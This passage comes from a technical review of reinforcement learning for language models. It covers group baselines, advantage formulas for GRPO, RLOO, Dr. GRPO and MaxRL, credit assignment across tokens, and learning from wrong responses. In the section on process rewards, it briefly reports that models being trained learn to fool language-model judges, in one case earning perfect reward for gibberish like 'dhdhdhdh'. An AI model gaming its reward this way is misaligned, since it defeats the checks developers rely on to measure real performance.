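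*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence from language models. It examines a method that trains for the best of K responses instead of the average one. The method sets each response's advantage to the amount by which that response is expected to beat the best of K − 1 others. This advantage can't be negative, so the method never directly suppresses a response, just as if its baseline were too low. Adding a baseline that made the advantages in each group sum to zero reduced the variance of the gradient by an average of 77.4% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Average pass@256 on five mathematics benchmarks improved by 2.4% in that model and by 5.2% in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These results fit the warning about low baselines, but the added baseline changed both the signs of the advantages and the variance of the gradient,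 so it isn't clear which change helped.

Decugis and colleagues tested the effect of the advantage's sign more directly in Qwen 2.5 7B by scaling the negative advantages up or down. Scaling them down made the model's entropy collapse, and scaling them up raised it. Scaling them down is equivalent to lowering the baseline and adjusting the size of the whole update. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) uses the baseline to control entropy, setting it to 0 when a prompt's pass rate is at or below a threshold and to 1 when it is above. The model then learns from its rare successes on hard prompts and from its remaining failures on easy ones.

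### Four ways to compare a group

A developer can't compute the expected reward exactly, so a training program has to estimate it. PPO usually trains a second network, called a critic, to predict it. The alternative is to sample several responses to the same prompt and compare their rewards. Four methods of this kind differ only slightly in their arithmetic:

- REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group.
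- Dr. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group, including the response itself.
- GRPO does the same, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
- MaxRL subtracts the group's average and divides by that average.

In a group of eight with two correct responses, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. With seven correct responses, they are 0.875 and 0.331. The advantages are then:

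| Method | Two correct: each correct response | Two correct: each wrong response | Seven correct: each correct response | Seven correct: the wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 0.86 | −0.29 | 0.14 | −1.00 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.13 | −0.88 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| MaxRL | 3.00 | −1.00 | 0.14 | −1.00 |

All four methods give more weight to the less common outcome. When correct responses are rare, each one gets a large positive advantage, and when all but one are correct, most of the update comes from the one mistake.

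RLOO and Dr. GRPO are nearly the same method. In a group of N responses, a response's reward minus the group average is always (N − 1)/N times its reward minus the average of the others. For eight responses the factor is 7/8, as the table shows. Takashiro and colleagues note that including a response's own reward in its baseline breaks the independence condition and so biases the gradient, but here the bias only changes the gradient's scale. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) points out that such a constant factor generally doesn't matter in practice, because the optimiser is insensitive to that scale.

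GRPO's division does matter, because the standard deviation differs between prompts. In the table, the lone mistake in the easy group gets an advantage of −2.65, more than four times the size of a mistake's advantage in the hard group. The division also gives small differences in reward about as much weight as large ones. The four scores at the start of this section have a standard deviation of 0.18, which gives GRPO advantages of −1.39, −0.28, 0.28 and 1.39. If the scores had differed by a hundredth as much, the advantages would have been almost the same. When a reward model does the scoring, noise in its scores for equally good responses can therefore produce a full-sized update.

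If a group has at least one success, MaxRL gives every wrong response an advantage of −1 and gives correct responses a larger advantage the rarer they are. MaxRL's absolute advantages add up to 12 in the hard group and 2 in the easy one. The totals are 3 and 1.75 for Dr. GRPO, and 6.9 and 5.3 for GRPO. GRPO therefore weights the two prompts more evenly than the other methods do.

### Groups with equal rewards

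A group whose responses are all correct or all wrong produces no update, because each reward equals the average and every advantage is zero.

For a verifier that returns 1 or 0, *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* gives the probability that all responses in a group receive the same reward as pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the pass rate and N the group size. With eight responses, this is under 1% for a pass rate of 50% and 10% for a pass rate of 25%, but 66% for a pass rate of 5% and 92% for a pass rate of 1%. The formula is symmetric, so the probability is also 66% for a prompt that the model solves 95% of the time. Keeping only prompts with pass rates between 20% and 80% limits the share of groups wasted this way to 17%. As training raises the pass rates, though, more and more groups have equal rewards.

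Using a baseline from outside the group can avoid this loss. In the text-feedback study, a model answers, receives written feedback and answers again. If good feedback makes all the second answers correct, comparing them only with each other gives no update, so the study calculates the baseline from the first answers. If the first answers averaged a reward of 0.25 and the second answers all earn 1, each second answer has an advantage of 0.75.

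An outside baseline can't help a model find a correct answer that it never produces. Training with one could suppress eight wrong answers, but, as the previous section showed, suppressing them doesn't show which alternative is right. Davis and Recht (2025) conclude in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that the starting model must already solve some of the problems, and that no refinement of policy gradient removes this requirement.

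The same limit makes rare bad responses hard to suppress. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) trained the small model DistilGPT2 to avoid toxic continuations of the prompt "This man is a". Limiting outputs to two tokens made it possible to calculate the total probability of outputs containing blocklisted words. RLOO and PPO reduced this probability quickly at first and then barely at all, because the model seldom sampled the remaining bad outputs. Training a second model to find low-reward outputs, and suppressing those too, reduced the probability much further with almost no change in average reward.

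### Normalisation changes the objective

Dividing all the advantages for one prompt by the same positive number changes how much that prompt counts relative to others, but not the direction of its update. Davis and Recht show that this is equivalent to training on a different objective.

With rewards of 1 and 0, the expected reward for a prompt is its pass rate p, so the ordinary update follows the gradient of p. Suppose a method multiplies the update by a weight w(p). By the chain rule, w(p) × gradient of p is the gradient of a function h(p) whose slope at p is w(p). The method therefore maximises the average of h(p) over the prompts. In large groups, the average reward approaches p and the standard deviation approaches √(p(1 − p)), which gives three cases:

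- RLOO and Dr. GRPO don't divide, so w = 1 and h(p) = p. They maximise the average pass rate.
- MaxRL divides by the average reward, so w = 1/p and h(p) = log p.
- GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so w = 1/√(p(1 − p)) and h(p) = 2 arcsin √p.

The weights differ most for very hard and very easy prompts:

| Pass rate | RLOO and Dr. GRPO | GRPO | MaxRL, very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 100 |
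| 25% | 1 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 87.5% | 1 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 1.01 |

These weights multiply the gradient of p, which is small when p is near 0 or 1. Decugis and colleagues write it as p(1 − p) times the difference between the average log-probability gradients of correct and wrong responses. If that difference is about equally large for all prompts, a prompt with a pass rate of 1% contributes 4% as much to the update as one with a pass rate of 50% under Dr. GRPO, 20% as much under GRPO, and 198% as much under MaxRL with very large groups. For a prompt with a pass rate of 99%, the figures are 4%, 20% and 2%. GRPO therefore emphasizes prompts that the model already solves almost every time more than either alternative does.

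MaxRL is short for *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar and colleagues, 2026), a name that comes from the logarithm in its objective. Supervised learning maximises the log-probability of the right label, and MaxRL aims to maximise log p, where p is the probability of getting a correct answer by any route. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, which equals the average gradient of log P(y) over correct responses only. MaxRL can therefore add up the gradients of the correct responses in a group and divide by their number, whereas REINFORCE divides by the group size. It then subtracts the average gradient of the whole group to reduce noise, which gives the advantages in the earlier table. Davis and Recht find that rejection sampling, which trains only on the correct responses, also has an objective close to log p.

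A finite group gives less than the full weight of 1/p on average, because many groups for a hard prompt contain no success. Tajwar and colleagues prove that the average weight is (1 − (1 − p)ᵀ)/p, where T is one less than the group size. At a pass rate of 1%, this weight is about 7 with 8 responses and 72 with 128. The corresponding objective combines pass@1 through pass@T, with pass@k weighted by 1/k. Extra samples make the estimate less noisy in both RLOO and MaxRL, but in MaxRL they also change the objective by adding terms that reward rare successes.

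### Does it help to favour hard prompts?

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to the plain pass rate. For a single prompt, p, log p and arcsin √p all rise together, so maximising one maximises the others. Over many prompts, a flexible enough model still maximises all three by always answering correctly. They also doubt that the logarithm should be called "maximum likelihood" when a prompt has more than one correct answer. But they accept that the weighting may affect how training proceeds, and that its practical effects over many prompts are hard to guess. Real training stops long before every pass rate reaches 100%, so which prompts improve first can matter a great deal.

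Tajwar and colleagues tested this in four settings. In image classification, they could compare against exact maximum likelihood, which is the standard supervised training method. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a reward of 1 for the right label. REINFORCE made no meaningful progress from its very low starting pass rate, even with many samples per image. MaxRL came close to supervised training once it had enough samples.

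They then trained a transformer with about 3 million parameters to solve a million different mazes and tested it on 256 new ones. Each run had 9,000 steps, and the group size ranged from 4 to 128. MaxRL with groups of 4 outperformed RLOO with groups of 128 at every pass@k they measured, and MaxRL with groups of 16 outperformed GRPO with groups of 128.

With a small fixed dataset, MaxRL's advantage took longer to appear. Tajwar and colleagues trained a model with 360 million parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for up to 50 passes over the data. RLOO and GRPO reached their best pass@1 after around 10 passes, while MaxRL overtook them at around 30 and kept improving. Pass@k fell far below the starting model's under RLOO and GRPO but stayed above it for much of the run under MaxRL.

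The largest test used Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, about 50,000 mathematics prompts, 16 responses per prompt and 1,000 training steps. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on pass@1 on four benchmarks. It improved pass@k over both GRPO and the starting model in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples to reach the same pass@k. This advantage assumes a perfect verifier to pick out the correct response, which a user may not have.

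These results are good evidence that the weighting matters, though all the models were small and all the rewards were 1 or 0. In a larger comparison, a different group, Decugis and colleagues, trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base on software engineering tasks and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of reported problems in real software that the model has to fix. They assumed that the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is proportional to k⁻ᵇ and estimated b. A larger b means that extra attempts help more. The base model had b = 0.39. Training with Dr. GRPO lowered it to 0.34, while training with MaxRL lowered it only to 0.37.

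Under this formula, about 17% of the initial failures remain after 100 attempts with the base model's slope, 18% with MaxRL's and 21% with Dr. GRPO's. Dr. GRPO produced the largest improvement shared by all tasks, but easier tasks gained more than hard ones. It updates the model most strongly on prompts with a 50% pass rate, and most of the training prompts were harder than that.

Decugis and colleagues also tried a weighting that pushes hardest on prompts with a pass rate of one third, and it kept the base model's slope of 0.39. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, weightings that peaked between 25% and 40% gave the best pass@100. They explain that concentrating on the very hardest prompts does less well partly because the update for such a prompt is noisy, since it depends on one or two lucky successes. Also, as training goes on, a growing share of the unsolved prompts are faulty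 or beyond the model's ability, so if a method always favours unsolved prompts, more and more of each update is noise.

Their own method, FADE, moves the peak to the model's current average pass rate. It emphasises hard prompts at the start, when the average is low, and shifts towards easier ones as the average rises. It also strengthens the penalties when entropy falls below a target. On LiveCodeBench it beat the best fixed weightings at every pass@k they measured.

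## Which parts of a response are reinforced?

A reward for a whole response doesn't show which tokens earned it, so GRPO and the other group methods give every token the same advantage. If a solution contains an arithmetic slip but later corrects it and reaches the right answer, the update reinforces the slip along with everything else. An update can also suppress a sound derivation because the response ends with a copying mistake. Working out which parts of a response deserve its reward is called credit assignment.

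### What repeated sampling can sort out

Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time, so a correct response has an advantage of 0.6 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.4. Some responses check the answer by substituting it back into the equation, and some contain an arithmetic slip. The table covers 100 responses. For each step, the last column adds up the advantages of the responses that contain it, which gives the total push towards or away from that step.

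| Step | Among 40 correct responses | Among 60 wrong responses | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the answer | 24 | 12 | +9.6 |
| Arithmetic slip | 8 | 36 | −9.6 |
| Stock opening phrase | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| Setting out a table | 24 | 22 | +5.6 |

The eight correct responses that contain a slip do reinforce it, by 4.8 in total. But the 36 wrong ones suppress it by 14.4, so on balance slips become rarer. Checks become more common, even though the update suppresses them in 12 responses. In general, if p is the pass rate, the average push per response is:

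p × (1 − p) × (share of correct responses with the step − share of wrong responses with the step)

For the check, this is 0.4 × 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.096. If a single logit determines whether a response includes the check, this is also the expected change in that logit at a step size of 1. The stock phrase is equally common in correct and wrong responses, so the increases and decreases in its probability cancel out.

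The cancelling takes many samples. Over 8 responses, the expected push on the check is 0.77 with a standard deviation of 0.88, so the actual push can easily be negative. Over 100 responses, the expected push is 9.6 with a standard deviation of 3.1. For a step that appears in 51% of correct responses and 49% of wrong ones, the expected push equals one standard deviation only after about 5,200 responses. Training on many prompts helps if the same kind of step occurs in many of them.

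Collecting more samples doesn't prevent training from reinforcing a feature that only accompanies success, such as setting out a table. In this example, tables make no difference to the result. Responses with a check succeed two thirds of the time and those without one succeed a quarter of the time, whether or not they include a table. But the model draws a table in 30 of the 36 responses with a check and in only 16 of the other 64, so tables are more common in successful responses and get more than half as much reinforcement as checks. Tables could even lower the chance of success slightly and still be reinforced. This reinforcement fades once nearly every response includes a check, but nothing then reverses its earlier effect.

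In practice, training reinforces a lot of faulty text. In *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in positively rewarded responses from the first 50 GRPO updates of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and found between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens inside marked errors at each checkpoint they analysed. In one response from a 4-billion-parameter model, the solution to a geometry problem broke off into corrupted formulas, Korean text and the word "Daisy" before it recovered and gave the right answer. The whole response, including the nonsense, received an advantage of 2.65, which is what GRPO gives the only correct response in a group of eight.

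Lou and colleagues also built an artificial task in which they knew the value of every step. In every setting they tried, giving each step credit for its own reward worked better than sharing one advantage across all steps. The gap grew with longer sequences, rarer good actions and smaller groups, which make averaging harder.

### How much can one number teach?

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a well-known version of this complaint in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called reinforcement learning "terrible", though better than the imitation that came before it, and compared it to "sucking supervision through a straw". A model may work for a minute and receive a single number, which training then applies to everything it did. A person who had found the answer would review the work and decide which parts had gone well.

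A reward of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit of information, and less when the outcome is predictable. It carries about 0.47 bits at a pass rate of 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers related to credit assignment, reports that DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens per response on AIME 2025, a difficult school mathematics competition, so each response gets at most one bit of feedback on about 23,000 choices. The problem is worse for agents that use tools. In one software-engineering setup, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task, and a single wrong tool call on the third turn can bring the same penalty on dozens of sensible actions after it.

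Karpathy said that every wrong turn on the way to a right answer gets reinforced. This is true of a single response, but the mistakes in the example still become rarer on average. His complaint is stronger when it concerns efficiency, because training needs a great many responses to average out the noise. Giving every token in a response the same advantage works tolerably when responses are short, and Zhang describes it as a crude approximation that becomes less informative as responses get longer.

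### Giving each step its own advantage

The alternative is to estimate the chance of success at each point in a response and credit each step with the change in that chance. Suppose the chance is 40% at the start, falls to 15% after a mistake, rises to 65% when the model corrects it, and reaches 100% with the right answer. The advantages are −0.25 for the mistake, 0.50 for the correction and 0.35 for the rest. They add up to 0.60, the advantage of the whole response, but now the update suppresses the mistake.

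PPO's critic is supposed to provide these estimates by predicting the final reward from the text so far. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) tested how well critics do this on mathematics problems. The critics' predictions were often far from the true probability of success, and their rankings of alternative next steps were barely better than random. This may explain why GRPO loses so little by dropping the critic.

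Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with direct measurements. A language model can continue from any point in its own text, so they restarted it after each reasoning step, sampled several continuations and measured the share that succeeded. Most steps changed the chance of success very little. In one of their examples, a single step contained the key insight, and after that step the model always finished correctly.

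They trained models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Their method beat PPO, GRPO, RLOO and two simpler methods. Each iteration usually took longer because of the extra sampling, but the method reached the other methods' best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. It also had higher test accuracy at the same training accuracy, so more of what the model learned carried over to new problems. The comparison with PPO is the cleanest evidence that better credit assignment helps, because the two methods differed only in how they estimated advantages.

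The measurements are unbiased but noisy. With ten continuations from each point and a chance of success near 50%, the estimated difference between two neighbouring points has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. Most steps change the chance of success by far less than that, so the method still relies on averaging. But it avoids the problem with the tables, because a table gets no credit on average if the model succeeds equally often with and without it when restarting from the same point.

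Restarting is harder when an agent acts on the outside world, because restoring the text doesn't restore a website or a database. Zhang shows that without such restarts, it may be impossible to tell from a log whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons, depending on something the log doesn't record, and always succeeds. The left button might always work, while the right one works only on the occasions when the agent pressed it, or the reverse might be true. The log would be the same in both cases, so no amount of such data can show which button is better.

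With process rewards, a scorer judges the individual steps of a response. Karpathy explained that this is hard to automate because there is usually no right answer to compare a partial solution with. Developers therefore use language models as judges, but the model being trained finds responses that fool them. Karpathy recalled a run in which the reward suddenly became perfect because the judge gave full marks to solutions that trailed off into "dhdhdhdh". He estimated that such a judge may work for 10 or 20 training steps but not for 100 or 1,000.

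A reward model may judge responses better when it has more information. In *ContextRL*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave their reward model a complete reference solution instead of only the final answer, so that it could reject responses that reached the right answer by poor reasoning. They found that such responses were common in training. Their 8-billion-parameter model, which works with images and text, performed about as well as the 32-billion-parameter version across 11 benchmarks. But the result doesn't show how much of the smaller model's performance came from checking the reasoning, because the larger model had served as the judge, written the reference solutions and explained the smaller model's mistakes so that it could try again. The judge still gave one reward per response, so good and bad steps within an accepted solution shared the same advantage.

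### Length and improbable tokens

Even when all tokens have the same advantage, they don't all have the same influence. In the original version of GRPO, one reason is that the method divides each response's contribution by its length. Take a group with two correct responses, of 100 and 1,000 tokens, and two wrong ones of the same lengths. The advantages are 1 and −1, so the weight per token is:

| Response | Original GRPO | Dividing by the group's 2,200 tokens |
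|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | 0.01 | 0.00045 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.001 | 0.00045 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.01 | −0.00045 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −0.00045 |

REINFORCE adds up the gradients of all the tokens in a response, whereas GRPO also divides the sum by the response's length. This division favours short responses among correct ones and long responses among wrong ones, because a response ten times as long gets a tenth of the reward or penalty per token.

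Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* that the developers of Dr. GRPO and DAPO, two variants of GRPO, saw responses grow longer without a proportional improvement in performance. Both teams blamed the length weighting. Dr. GRPO drops the division by each response's length, and DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, as in the last column. Longer responses don't always result from this bias, since hard problems may need more reasoning.

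A sampled token also changes the logits more when its probability p was low. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the sizes of all the logit changes add up to 2(1 − p) times the token's weight. A token with a probability of 10% therefore causes 90 times as much change as one with the same weight and a probability of 99%.

Yang and colleagues examined the consequences in a 7-billion-parameter model as it trained on logic puzzles. When they updated the model only on tokens with probabilities below 25%, the changes in all tokens' probabilities closely resembled those from a full update. Tokens above 75% changed more in probability under this update than when the model was updated on them alone. In a full update, slightly fewer than half of the probable tokens with positive advantages became more probable. For the rest, the side effects of updates on other tokens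 outweighed their own reinforcement, much as in the distillation experiments described earlier.

Yang and colleagues tried two remedies: shrinking the advantages of improbable tokens, and updating the model on improbable tokens before probable ones. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the first improved performance on the puzzles by 35.9%, the second by 38.5%, and both together by 46.2%. Yet *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* reports gains from giving improbable tokens more weight. In the same paper, preventing Qwen2.5-Math-7B from sampling its least probable tokens during training made the results much worse, even when those tokens together held only 5% of the probability.

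A rule based on probability alone can't distinguish an improbable token that is a useful new idea from one that is nonsense. Lou and colleagues try to separate them by context, reducing a token's positive advantage by up to 90% if its probability is far below what is typical at that point. The threshold is about 1% where the model is almost certain of the next token, but only 0.05% where it spreads its probability evenly over 20 tokens, so an unusual token there can keep its full advantage.

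This improved average accuracy on eight benchmarks by 2.2 to 3.2 percentage points over GRPO in four models. A version that used only the token's probability scored 29.8% in the smallest model, against 31.7% for the full method. Reducing the credit of randomly chosen tokens by the same amount gave 27.0%. In the same comparisons, shrinking the advantages of all improbable tokens, as Yang and colleagues did, gained only 0.2 to 1.1 points over GRPO. Their large improvement on logic puzzles evidently doesn't carry over to mathematics and science questions.

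### Which tokens change

Several studies have compared models before and after training to find where they differ. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) first measured the entropy of the model's predictions. In a million tokens of reasoning by Qwen3-8B, about half had an entropy below 0.01, meaning the model was practically certain which token came next. The 20% with the highest entropy included many words such as "however", "because" and "suppose", where an argument can take different directions. Word endings and pieces of formulas had the lowest entropy.

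Wang and colleagues then trained models with DAPO but computed updates from only that 20% of tokens. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with training on every token, was:

| Base model | All tokens | Highest-entropy 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% |

Training on the other 80% alone did much worse, partly because tokens the model was sure of produce almost no gradient. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) suggests another reason. The entropy distributions of tokens in correct and failed responses were nearly identical at the low end and diverged only at the high end, where tokens from failed responses were more common. If the confident tokens themselves are also much the same in both, the increases and decreases in their probability cancel out, as they do for the stock phrase. The benefit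 of dropping these tokens seems to depend on model size, though. When Lou and colleagues tried the same restriction on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it scored 28.7%, compared with 28.6% for GRPO.

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the next-token probabilities Qwen2.5-32B assigned to the same text before and after training. The probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions after training with DAPO, and at more than 98% after SimpleRL, a more tightly constrained GRPO recipe. Supervised fine-tuning changed far more positions. On average, reward training changed the probabilities most near the start of a response, and somewhat more at the end than in the middle.

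To find out whether these few changes mattered, Meng and colleagues let one model write and replaced its token with one sampled from the other model wherever their predictions differed enough. These are the results on AIME 2024:

| Model writing | Tokens from | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
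| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Replacing a few dozen tokens was enough to transfer or remove all of SimpleRL's improvement. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of replacements, so the improvement didn't depend on one decisive token. The replacements from the base model mostly looked reasonable to a human reader, but they still made the solution go wrong. It doesn't follow that a short list of words would have the same effect, because the procedure uses both models at every position to decide whether to replace the token.

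Training mostly reordered options that the base model already ranked highly. Where the two models' predictions differed substantially, the trained model's top option was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time with DAPO and 90% with SimpleRL. With DAPO, only about 5% of these top options had a probability below 1% in the base model. Meng and colleagues think that promoting these unlikely options may still be important for the improvement.

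DAPO changed tokens that the base model had predicted confidently, as well as tokens with high entropy. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* compared ways of choosing which of the base model's tokens to replace. Replacing about 10% of them recovered the trained model's accuracy when the researchers chose the tokens whose probability had fallen most during training. Choosing by the difference between the two models' predictions required more replacements, and choosing by entropy required the most.

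A training recipe's success is also a risky basis for inferring which tokens matter. Meng and colleagues gave more weight to tokens whose probabilities had recently changed a lot, and separately to tokens whose probabilities had changed little. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy rose from 42.5% to 45.1% with the first weighting and to 44.9% with the second. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) finds that the success of token-selection methods is closely related to how strongly they restrain growth in entropy. A method may therefore help by keeping training stable, whether or not it picks out the tokens that matter most for reasoning.

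A model's internal activations give a different picture of where it changes. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell early from late checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B by these activations. The classifiers scored 0.93 at the final answer and close to chance at the reasoning steps, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Other classifiers detected planted arithmetic errors about equally well at all 13 checkpoints. But this small model's accuracy on school arithmetic had risen only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was much less change to find than in Qwen2.5-32B.

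## Is suppressing bad responses as useful as reinforcing good ones?

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models on either only their correct responses or only their wrong ones. The models trained only on wrong responses did about as well on a single attempt as models trained in the usual way, on both, and often did better over many attempts. This may be surprising, since a wrong response rules out only itself, while a correct one gives the model something to repeat.

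### Learning from successes or failures alone

Zhu and colleagues mainly used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the 7,500 training problems in MATH, with eight responses to each problem. In one version, every correct response had an advantage of 1 and the training program ignored the wrong ones. In another, every wrong response had an advantage of −1 and the program ignored the correct ones. They also tried PPO, GRPO and a weighted version of REINFORCE that gave correct responses an advantage of 0.1 and wrong ones −1. These are the percentages of problems solved:

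| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Reinforcement only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Suppression only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Weighted | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, reinforcement alone improved first-attempt accuracy by 11 points, but with four or more attempts the model did worse than before training. Suppression alone improved first-attempt accuracy slightly more, and with 256 attempts the model did no worse than before training. It also kept the model's entropy close to its starting level, while reinforcement alone reduced it quickly. The AIME results show the same pattern but are weaker evidence, because that test has only 30 problems and the pass@256 scores differ by at most four problems.

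The contrast was sharper in Qwen3-4B. This model can reason at length before it answers ("thinking" mode) or answer directly, and Zhu and colleagues trained it in the direct mode. Its pass@1 on MATH reached 94.0% with suppression alone and 93.9% with GRPO, close to the 94.5% that the untrained model scored in thinking mode. Reinforcement alone didn't improve the model, and it clearly lowered its results on MATH and another competition test. The model already had the ability to do better, but reinforcing its direct answers made it more likely to keep answering in the way that limited its results.

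These differences are odd, because the two kinds of training differ only in their baseline, which doesn't affect the average update. For rewards of 1 and 0, reinforcement alone amounts to a baseline of 0, suppression alone to a baseline of 1, and the weighted version to a baseline of 0.91. Something that the average leaves out must therefore cause the differences. Possible causes include the noise in individual updates, the four updates that Zhu and colleagues made from each batch, and the division of each response's contribution by its length.

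When a model solves a problem every time, there are no bad responses to suppress. Reinforcement still strengthens whichever correct responses the model samples, so the others become rarer. Sampling noise is a likely cause, since Chung and colleagues found that low baselines make a policy commit to whatever it has just sampled.

Performance declined noticeably when Zhu and colleagues continued suppression alone for hundreds of updates, which didn't happen with the weighted version. They suggest using suppression alone as a warm-up before ordinary training. They tested only Qwen models, which are unusually good at mathematics before any reinforcement learning.

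Reinforcement alone can also produce most of the accuracy gain. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren et al., 2025) compares GRPO with a version that sets all negative advantages to zero, using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 19.1% to 41.1% with GRPO and to 39.8% with the modified version. The evaluation used only one attempt per problem, so it would not have detected any loss of variety in the model's responses.

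### Where the freed probability goes

Zhu and colleagues explain their result by the shift in the four-response example, where the probability freed by a penalty went mostly to the response that was already most likely. That response was wrong in the example, but when a model is already good at mathematics, the likely alternatives are often good ones.

They also point out that penalties leave basic grammar and notation largely intact. If the model is almost certain of a token, the token's probability barely changes when it appears in a wrong response. An entropy bonus, a common way to preserve variety, lacks this protection. It lowers the probability of the most likely tokens even when they are right, and raises the probability of implausible ones because they are unlikely. Another advantage of penalties is that the updates stop once the model stops making mistakes.

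The formula behind this account isn't quite the one that training uses. Zhu and colleagues differentiate the probability of the sampled token, whereas REINFORCE differentiates its logarithm. For a suppressed token with probability p, and another token with probability q, the logit changes are proportional to:

| | Suppressed token | Other token |
|---|---|---|
| Formula in the paper | −p(1 − p) | pq |
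| Standard update | −(1 − p) | q |

The paper's formula would be correct in a sum over all possible responses, but in an average over samples it counts p twice, because each response is already sampled with probability p.

The extra factor multiplies all the changes equally, so it doesn't alter how the other tokens share the freed probability. But it matters a great deal for improbable tokens. At p = 1%, the paper's formula gives a change of −0.0099, while the standard update gives −0.99, a hundred times as much. A penalty on an unusual token that would be almost harmless under the paper's formula is therefore close to the largest possible under the standard update. If a wrong response contains an unusual but sound idea, the standard update strongly suppresses that idea.

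The mistake affects the explanation but not the experiments. Zhu and colleagues trained with the ratio of the current probability to the probability at the time of sampling. At the start of each batch, the gradient of this ratio equals that of the log-probability. *AGPO* (2026) restates their weighted method using log-probabilities.

### When wrong responses drag down right ones

Suppressing a wrong response can also make a correct one less probable. Researchers call this likelihood displacement, a term that also covers cases where the correct response's probability barely rises. They first described it in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Deng and colleagues looked for it in GRPO.

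Researchers sampled eight responses to each problem from each of three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and kept the problems that had both correct and wrong responses. For each of these problems, they made one GRPO update, measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct responses, and then restored the original model. Many correct responses became only slightly more probable, and in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model a good share became less probable. When the researchers removed the penalties for wrong responses, the log-probability of correct responses often rose several times as much on the problems that had shown the smallest gains.

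This happens because responses share parameters, so training on one changes another's log-probability in proportion to how much their gradients overlap. Suppose a group contains two correct responses with advantages of 1 and two wrong ones with advantages of −1. The first correct response has an overlap of 1 with itself, 0.2 with the other correct response, 0.9 with a nearly identical wrong response, and 0.1 with the other wrong one. Its log-probability changes in proportion to 1 + 0.2 − 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.2. Without the penalties on the wrong responses, the total would be 1.2. If both wrong responses had an overlap of 0.9, the total would be −0.6, and the correct response would become less probable even though the update reinforced it.

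Consistent with this explanation, wrong responses to the affected problems tended to be nearly correct or to have the right answer in the wrong format. In one example, the model had to count the odd primes below 30. A wrong response listed the primes correctly and set out the right method, but then left 29 out of the final list and answered 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalised every token in the response equally, including the correct steps.

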